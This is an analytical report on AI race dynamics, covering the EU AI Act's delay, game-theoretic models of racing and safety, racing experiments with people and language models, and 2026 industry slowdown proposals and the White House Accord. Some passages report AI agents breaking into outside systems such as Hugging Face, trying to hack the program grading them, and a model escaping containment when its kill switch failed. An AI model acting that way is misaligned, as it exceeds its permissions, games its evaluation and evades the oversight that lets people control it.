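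The lack of standards did make the Act harder to comply with. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard formally recognised by the EU, can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. Without one, companies have to work out for themselves what a requirement such as sufficient accuracy means, and they risk a fine if a regulator disagrees. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, and were still working on the others.

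Companies lobbied for a delay at the same time. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with companies' submissions. CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE, two associations whose members include large American technology companies, both asked for the rules to start at least 12 months after standards were published. Meta wanted a pause so that the EU did not risk "falling behind in the global AI race". The two campaign groups, which oppose the changes, report that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023.

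The order of events fits both explanations, lobbying and late standards. The standards bodies missed their first deadline in April 2025. In July, more than 40 European chief executives, including Mistral's Arthur Mensch, asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission publicly refused. The standards bodies missed their second deadline in August, Draghi asked for a pause in September, and the Commission proposed one in November. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to relax its digital rules throughout this period. The two explanations are hard to separate because the lobbyists cited the missing standards, and companies supply many of the experts who write those standards.

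Industry got less than it wanted. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring will start in December 2027 whenever the standards appear, while DIGITALEUROPE's formula would delay them until at least June 2028 if the last standard appears in June 2027. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) also wanted deeper changes to the law, and in February it urged lawmakers not to rush through a lightly amended version to secure the delay. In Parliament, several centrist and right-wing groups thought the package did too little for business, while the Greens and the Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all.

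If fear of losing an AI race had been the main reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules, it would probably have postponed its rules for frontier models too. It kept those on schedule, and the AI Office began enforcing them in August 2026. According to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The frontier-model rules were ready to use because the code of practice had been available since July 2025. However, they mostly affect American companies, while the high-risk rules would have burdened European manufacturers, banks and employers, so a government protecting its own industry might have made the same choice.

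Late standards and missing authorities are enough to explain why the EU postponed the high-risk rules, but not why it softened the literacy duty, extended concessions for small companies to medium-sized ones, or moved machinery to separate rules. Competitiveness is a better explanation for those changes. They are fairly modest, and the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, dismisses them as "more cosmetic than real".

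The delay also seems unlikely to help Europe compete. The Act applies to every company that sells AI in the EU, so the delay saves American and Chinese suppliers the same costs as European ones. Smaller European companies may gain more, because compliance takes up a larger share of their budgets. European businesses that only use AI also gain if more products reach them sooner. Neither benefit makes it likely that a European laboratory will overtake OpenAI.

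### Who controls the money, and on what conditions

| State-backed money | Who controls it | Known safety conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MGX's shares in American laboratories | An Abu Dhabi firm chaired by the national security adviser | None |
| G42's data centres and models | A state-linked company that needs American export licences | Security rules for chips; G42's own framework for models |
| EU AI factories and gigafactories | The EU and member states, with private investors in gigafactories | None known beyond EU law |
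| Bpifrance's stake in Mistral | A French public bank with a minority holding | None known beyond EU law |

In Abu Dhabi, the same small group of people controls the investor, the developer and much of national security policy. This group could impose or drop safety conditions very quickly, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had. In Europe, public money passes through many institutions, and changing the AI Act took a proposal, months of negotiation and a public vote. This process slowed the change and exposed the lobbying behind it, but did not prevent the delay to the Act's requirements.

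The EU also relies on law rather than ownership to make developers careful. Mistral has to follow the same rules for general-purpose models whether or not Bpifrance owns shares in it. Those rules also apply to OpenAI and Anthropic because they sell their models in Europe. The AI Office can therefore demand safety measures from laboratories that MGX finances without any known safety conditions.

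## Whether racing lowers safety: formal models and experiments

The lack of known safety conditions on state investment may or may not matter, depending on how competition and public money change a developer's incentives to be careful. Companies rarely let outsiders watch them choose between another test and an earlier launch, so researchers have built mathematical models of the choice and asked people and language models to play racing games. The mathematical models can show which conclusions follow from their assumptions, but not whether real companies or governments fit those assumptions.

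### Teams that gain by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster.

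A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. The teams do not care who wins when e = 0, and they consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The three researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are n teams and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount d raises its chance of winning by d/µ. Taking the win from a rival is worth e, the level of enmity, if the AI works, which has probability s, so the expected gain is d × s × e/µ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses d/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises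 with µ, because a team's place in the race then depends more on skill than on haste.

The table gives the probability of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the paper's formulas. At that value, the most skilled team possible gains twice as much from its skill as it could from dropping every precaution.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
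|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous in the model when every team's capability is public. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (a value of 1) and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because more caution would tempt the second team to overtake it. A lead of 0.8 would cut that chance to 20 per cent. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a healthy lead gives the leader room to be careful, but it also means that a close second can make the leader reckless.

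Adding teams can, however, make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others when skill matters this much. With µ (the importance of skill) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

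Openness looks safer in later models. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites earlier work by Emery-Xu and others, who found that publishing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a very hostile race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities. The results probably differ partly because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot make agreements, so information about a rival can only alarm them, whereas competitors who meet repeatedly can use it to check that the other side is holding back. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy could obstruct the trust that an agreement needs.

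### A worked example with two companies

This example uses invented numbers to show how the value of a rival's success changes a company's choice. Two companies each choose to work safely or fast. To each company, winning is worth 100, a rival's win is worth r, and a disaster is worth 0. The risk of disaster is 5 per cent if the winner worked safely and 30 per cent if it worked fast. A fast company always beats a safe one, and two companies that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

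If both companies work safely, each expects 95 per cent of the average of 100 and r. A company that works fast against a safe rival is certain to win, so it expects 70 per cent of 100, or 70. The table gives one company's expected result in each case.

| | Both safe | Fast against a safe rival | Safe against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 47.5 | 70 | 0 | 35 |
| r = 60 | 76 | 70 | 42 | 56 |
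| r = 60, subsidy raises the prize to 150 | 99.75 | 105 | 42 | 73.5 |
| The same, plus a grant of 10 for safe work | 109.75 | 105 | 52 | 73.5 |

When r is 0, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by working fast whatever its rival does, so both rush and each expects 35, though each would expect 47.5 if both worked safely.

When r is 60, a company that expects its rival to work safely does better by working safely too (a payoff of 76, against 70 for rushing). If it expects the rival to rush, it does better by rushing as well (56, against 42 for working safely). This is a trust dilemma, in which both companies prefer mutual care but neither wants to be careful alone. With these payoffs, a company should work safely only if it is more than 70 per cent sure that its rival will.

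A subsidy that raises the prize for winning to 150 reverses the result. A company facing a safe rival now expects 105 from rushing and 99.75 from working safely. The subsidy makes the company's own win more attractive compared with its rival's, even though the technology is the same. If only one company has the larger prize, it rushes whatever the other does, and the other then does better by rushing too. Giving each company 50 whatever the outcome would not change their choices.

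If a government pays a grant of 10 only for safe work, a company with a safe rival once again does best by working safely, expecting 109.75 rather than 105. The grant is too small to change the behavior of companies that are already working fast, because a company that switched to safe work alone would expect only 52 instead of 73.5. The grant would have to exceed 31.5 to make safe work the better choice against a fast rival. The government must also be able to tell safe work from fast work.

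If the two companies are in different countries, a grant from one government is not enough. Suppose both companies have the prize of 150 but only one receives the grant of 10. The company without the grant rushes, and the grant is too small to keep the other company careful. Each government would have to pay its own company, or one government would have to pay much more than 10.

### What cheap computing does to safety

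Governments often support AI companies by making compute cheaper, as the EU does through its AI factories. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning but can make the system harder to keep safe.

If the developers are identical, the effect of cheaper compute depends on how quickly safety becomes harder, a rate Jensen and colleagues call θ. They use α for how well safety responds to compute and β for how well performance does. Cheaper compute for everyone makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

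If α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is 1. A developer that doubles its spending on both performance and safety then lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5, and raises them by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5. θ could be low, or even negative, for products that customers will buy only if they are safe, such as self-driving cars. Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for frontier models, so the EU cannot use the theory to determine whether cheap computing makes AI safer.

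A government could also subsidise a single developer, such as a national champion. Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy can reduce safety, while a very large one always raises it. With a large enough advantage, the favoured developer no longer has to worry about its rivals and can spend freely on safety. But this works only if the rivals become practically unable to compete and the developer wants to win rather than to have powerful AI sooner. The United States could hardly give a developer such an advantage over Chinese laboratories backed by their own government and investors.

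Supporting the more careful developer can increase the risk of disaster, because its rival may cut corners to keep up and the careful developer may be unable to make up for the added danger. In many versions of the model, it was safer to subsidise the developer that worried less about a disaster. A comfortable lead reduced the pressure on that developer to cut corners, and the more worried one would not take great risks to catch up. Helping the careful developer improved safety more reliably when only the winner could cause a disaster and the rival thought safety was trivially easy.

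These results show that Anthropic could become safer while the industry became more dangerous, but they do not refute Amodei's defence of taking Gulf money to keep up. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many sets of parameter values but did not prove the results in general, and they warn against applying lessons from extreme cases to moderate subsidies.

Financial incentives tied to developers' conduct are more promising. A 2021 study by Han and colleagues compared taxes on unsafe development with rewards for safe development. Both reduced risk under some conditions, but only the taxes could suppress useful innovation.

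### Gan's estimate of what racing costs

In November 2026 the economist Li Gan tried to estimate how much competition speeds up AI laboratories. The model covers three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5 per cent of the compute, and the rest serves customers.

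The danger at any moment follows this equation:

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here λ is the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if none has happened yet. Using systems at their current level of capability carries danger h. Capability grows at speed v, and each step upwards adds danger k because nobody yet knows how the new system will behave. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to 36 per cent of what it would have been.

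In this equation, going slower exposes the laboratories to danger for more months, but they know more about safety when they reach each new level. With Gan's numbers, the added knowledge matters more, so delay reduces the total risk. Delay would increase it if safety research taught the laboratories nothing.

The three laboratories in the model hurry for two main reasons. First, they compete for commercial leadership, and a year's lead over a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by 2.5. Second, a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, but a laboratory that slows down reduces only its own third of the danger.

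A month's delay lowers a racing laboratory's expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent, with 0.25 per cent from waiting longer and 2.5 per cent from worse odds of winning. Its delay alone provides only a third of the hazard reduction that would result if all three laboratories delayed, so it accepts the delay only if that total reduction would be at least about 0.083. A rule that slows every laboratory equally leaves their odds unchanged, so a total reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify another month.

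The table gives the results. The 20 months for the two unrestrained rivals comes from applying Gan's formula to their share of compute.

| Situation | Compute spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back, two race | 0.06% and 35% | About 20 months for the rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
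| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Restraint by one laboratory alone achieves only 27 per cent of the risk reduction that the full common rule does. The other two still create most of the danger, and each still wants to arrive before the other. They reduce the share of their compute they use for capability from 50 per cent to 35 per cent, but this is not nearly enough.

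In Gan's model, extra safety work also lowers the risk of catastrophe much less when laboratories are racing. If every laboratory had to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety, racing laboratories would raise the share they use for capability from 50 to 75 per cent by taking compute away from customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. If the laboratories also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 per cent. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety audits, will not slow the race.

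Adding laboratories raises the risk, from 53 per cent with two to 81 per cent with four. It usually does so in *Racing to the Precipice* as well. Complete openness would help. If every laboratory immediately published its findings about capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and only in part, and foreign competitors can also read what they publish.

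These figures depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability, then adjusted the strength of the commercial contest until the model produced that share. The 18-month race is therefore an assumption rather than a prediction, and the finding that the contest explains most of the haste follows partly from how Gan set up the model.

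The 69-month result rests on a questionable assumption about compute. In Gan's model, the laboratories' compute doubles every six months, however slowly they develop AI. Over 69 months it would grow about 2,900-fold, while the laboratories used almost none of it to improve their models. Investors might not pay for that growth. If the laboratories built fewer data centres as a result, development under a common rule would be slower still.

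Gan also tested a lower risk, with racing carrying a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule then reduces the chance to 3.8 per cent, an improvement of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, although those do not assume a takeoff at full speed. No commercial contest in the model is strong enough to make laboratories spend half their compute on capability if the risk is below about 12 per cent or the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The direction of the main result stays the same in most of Gan's tests, but its size is very uncertain.

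### Whether two states would agree to stop

Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, and a common rule for American laboratories would not bind Chinese ones. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute the common view that the American and Chinese governments could never agree to hold back because each would gain by cheating. They start from the beliefs of those who want to race, assuming that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that both governments know this.

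Each government would then have reason to attack the other's project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to prevent that. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their own country's courts and legislature as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman argue that if all this is true, each state should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence rather than that both try.

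Katzke and Futerman represent this with a trust dilemma like the worked example with r at 60. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11 per cent) that its rival will do the same, compared with 70 per cent in the worked example. They conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. That holds only if mutual restraint is so much better than a race, and their payoffs are illustrative rather than estimates.

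They also explain why a state that recognises the danger might still go ahead. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. The United States will go ahead if it believes that stopping would leave a 20 per cent chance of China building superintelligence, with results it considers just as bad. An agreement that the United States trusted would lower that 20 per cent estimate, which is why inspection is so important.

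They are hopeful about inspection because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see. They concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, since civilian and military uses look almost the same, but they expect a superintelligence project to stand out. This is the weakest step in their argument, because American companies pursue superintelligence by training general-purpose models that they also sell to the public. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre and still not know whether they were being used to pursue superintelligence or to build commercial products.

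*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is in a state's own interest. Its model has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which can race or pause. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that paused has none. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe means a loss of C.

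The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. It gives the threshold above which a state would choose to pause, measured as the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of a safe win. The uncertainty is about what it takes to build superintelligence, which makes the winner harder to predict.

| Assumptions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause even if the rival races |
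|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. A government that considers human extinction possible could easily judge a catastrophe to be more than 8.9 times as bad, while one that expects only an expensive accident would race. Pausing is more attractive when it is unclear who would win or when the prize for winning is smaller.

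The model's results change when one state is ahead. The frontrunner is likely to win even if it is careful, so it needs less persuasion to pause. The laggard has more to gain by racing, and in some cases it races while the frontrunner pauses. American officials fear this outcome. Because American models lead by seven months on average, the case of unequal rivals is more relevant than that of equal ones. The model therefore gives some support to those who doubt that China would follow an American pause, unless China also feared a catastrophe enough.

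Roussel and colleagues based the 15 per cent risk on surveys of experts and acknowledge that it is very uncertain. They also treat a pause as perfectly safe, even though one of the two states still wins in the end. A real moratorium might lead to no superintelligence at all, or only postpone the danger. They model each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, which leaves out elections, lobbying and the chance to respond to cheating.

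Their evidence that governments increasingly fear a loss of control is weaker than their theory. They cite open letters and the international Bletchley Declaration from 2023, and Biden's executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues similarly urge the United States to work on safety alone and with other countries, and add that a race could push nuclear powers to hand launch decisions to AI. Leonard Dung co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

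### An experiment with people

All these models assume that competitors calculate their best choice, which people may not do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used an online game to test how people behave. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

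Unsafe development also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for safe development. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, and the actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

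The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Before collecting data, they registered two main predictions. The first was that people would choose safe development more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and the second was that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held, as the difference between the two risk levels was almost zero and a separate test of willingness to gamble did not predict who chose safe development.

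The design may help to explain the first result. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe round is enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round game, that round carries a setback risk of 6.7 per cent under the 60 per cent maximum and 10 per cent under the 90 per cent maximum. A player who wanted to play only one unsafe round had little reason to treat the two maximums differently.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent version after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. They report a significant difference between this version and the two riskier ones, but they are inconsistent about the direction of the difference. In one caption, they describe more unsafe play at the higher risks, but their fitted model and regression estimates indicate less.

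The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were a little over half as high after a round in which both had played safe as after one in which only the rival had played unsafe. Players who took a risk in the first round also tended to take more risks later.

The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence that this leads players to take risks is less solid. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis did not account for first-round choices. Being ahead did not have the same effect if the player had just made an unsafe choice. In the preregistered type of analysis,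 the effects of the rival's last move and the player's position both fell just short of significance. The experiment does not establish that people take risks to catch up, though the idea is plausible and deserves another test.

The experiment also cannot show that competition made anyone less careful, because every participant had a rival and the researchers varied only the risk. No comparison group faced the same choices and payments alone, so people may have chosen unsafe development simply because it paid more in each round.

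### The same game with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The table shows how often each group chose unsafe development in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
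| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but its sequences of choices differed from people's. A computer analysis sorted the games into 11 common patterns, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

The language models also differed in how they reacted to falling behind. In Pham and colleagues' races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. When the instructions described its executive as very willing to take risks, it chose unsafe development less often when last (50 per cent) than when leading (63 per cent). Adding players had no consistent effect, unlike in the formal models.

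It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The researchers tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of play only 22 per cent of the time and expected winnings only 17 per cent. Its choices also changed when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters, although the game was the same. Stronger models would probably do better, but without that test, their cautious choices could reflect the wording of the question more than any weighing of risk.

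Neither experiment can show how governments would behave. The people played as individuals for small stakes, the models had nothing at stake, and neither had to answer to voters, generals or companies. Players could see exactly what their rival had done in the last round, but the US and Chinese governments cannot see exactly what each other's laboratories have done. The players also could not sign a binding agreement. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas a serious AI accident could harm the rival country and people who had no part in the decision. A more informative experiment would give some pairs a risk of disaster that would harm both players, a treaty they could sign and imperfect inspections, and would have other participants make the same choices without a rival.

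## The 2026 slowdown proposals and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In Gan's model, a common rule slows a race far more than one laboratory's restraint does. American AI companies tried weak forms of both in the autumn of 2026. In September, several of their leaders called for slower or more careful development, and on the 29th, six companies signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model.

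### The September statements

The leaders spoke out after a summer in which AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In the most serious case, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives.

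Dario Amodei published the main proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in a personal capacity on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the OpenAI agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offered this as a worry rather than a calculated forecast.

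Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures. He argues that an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

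1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to giving outside evaluators access. In October it gave employee-like access to six staff at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. The slowdown itself depended on other companies. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

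Other leaders agreed with him but promised less. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Musk also proposed that rival companies test each other's models before release, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*. Amazon called for "rigorous testing", according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray* (2026).

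A developer that delays a model's launch can still use the model to build the next one. Musk's plan would probably have delayed launches too, and it would have given each company a close look at its competitors' products. None of these leaders publicly offered to develop AI more slowly than their rivals. OpenAI did stop some work that month, but only after an accident. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* links to its earlier story that OpenAI had paused training its most powerful models because one escaped containment and its kill switch failed.

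### What the companies agreed with the White House

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and ordered federal agencies to use the term on the same day, so the title does not refer only to systems far beyond AGI.

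Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
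3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks use a similar arrangement for financial risk, but they also have a regulator that can fine or close them. The Accord has no equivalent. It creates no legal duties, and TechSpot found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

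The Accord also sets no limit on speed. A company that follows all four layers might have to delay a release while it fixes a problem, but it could train a more powerful model every month if its auditors were satisfied. The Accord asks for little that is new. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices, including controls meant to block cyberattacks. OpenAI had such controls when the model behind the Hugging Face breach got around the mechanism isolating it from the internet. An outside auditor might have found that weakness earlier, so the third layer could be useful even where the first already exists.

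The signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this. There is no sign that the Accord has gained legal force since. On 30 November, Amodei was still proposing an outline for federal legislation.

### The case for self-policing

David Sacks defended the Accord as the right division of labour. He credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He had already said that safety was the developers' job and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

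Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a better argument a week before the signing, when he said the government should not become a "liability shield" for the laboratories (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). If officials approved a model that later caused a disaster, its maker could blame them. Amodei answers that a law can require testing and still leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He wants both because a court can award damages only after someone has been hurt, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

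Self-policing is also faster than legislation. The companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, whereas Congress has debated federal AI rules since 2025 without passing any. Developers also know their systems better than officials do. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reported from San Francisco that investors and start-up founders welcomed the hands-off approach. However, they would also have had to pay for stricter rules.

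Two weeks before the Accord, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments were only a start and that safety would need enforceable standards and independent oversight. Amodei also called the Accord "a start". On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them, but if the directors also ignored them, the Accord would give no one outside the company the power to intervene.

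Gan found that the Accord would not slow a race, because it calls for safety work but leaves each company free to compete on speed. The administration did not want it to do more. Sacks objected to regulation that month mainly because he thought the danger was exaggerated, a view that does not depend on competition with China. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that other critics of regulation did mention that competition.

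### Antitrust law

American companies cannot simply agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between rivals to delay better products would leave customers with worse ones for longer. Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, despite its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. A company acting alone may delay its own model for any reason, and competitors have more freedom to agree on a shared safety test than on a launch date.

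Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement.

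The lawsuit looks weak if it rests only on those statements. Executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed on anything, and OpenAI had its own reasons to delay Astra. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because lawyers may advise executives to stop talking to each other. The Accord does not remove that risk. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and a president's signature does not exempt a private agreement from antitrust law.

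The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of those who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let large companies protect their profits in the name of safety. Guidance could clarify which talks are legally safe, such as sharing information about dangerous incidents, but it would probably not cover an agreement to cap the rate of progress. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than making a deal with each other.

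### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights (the trained parameters) from theft and to improve alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the decision, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

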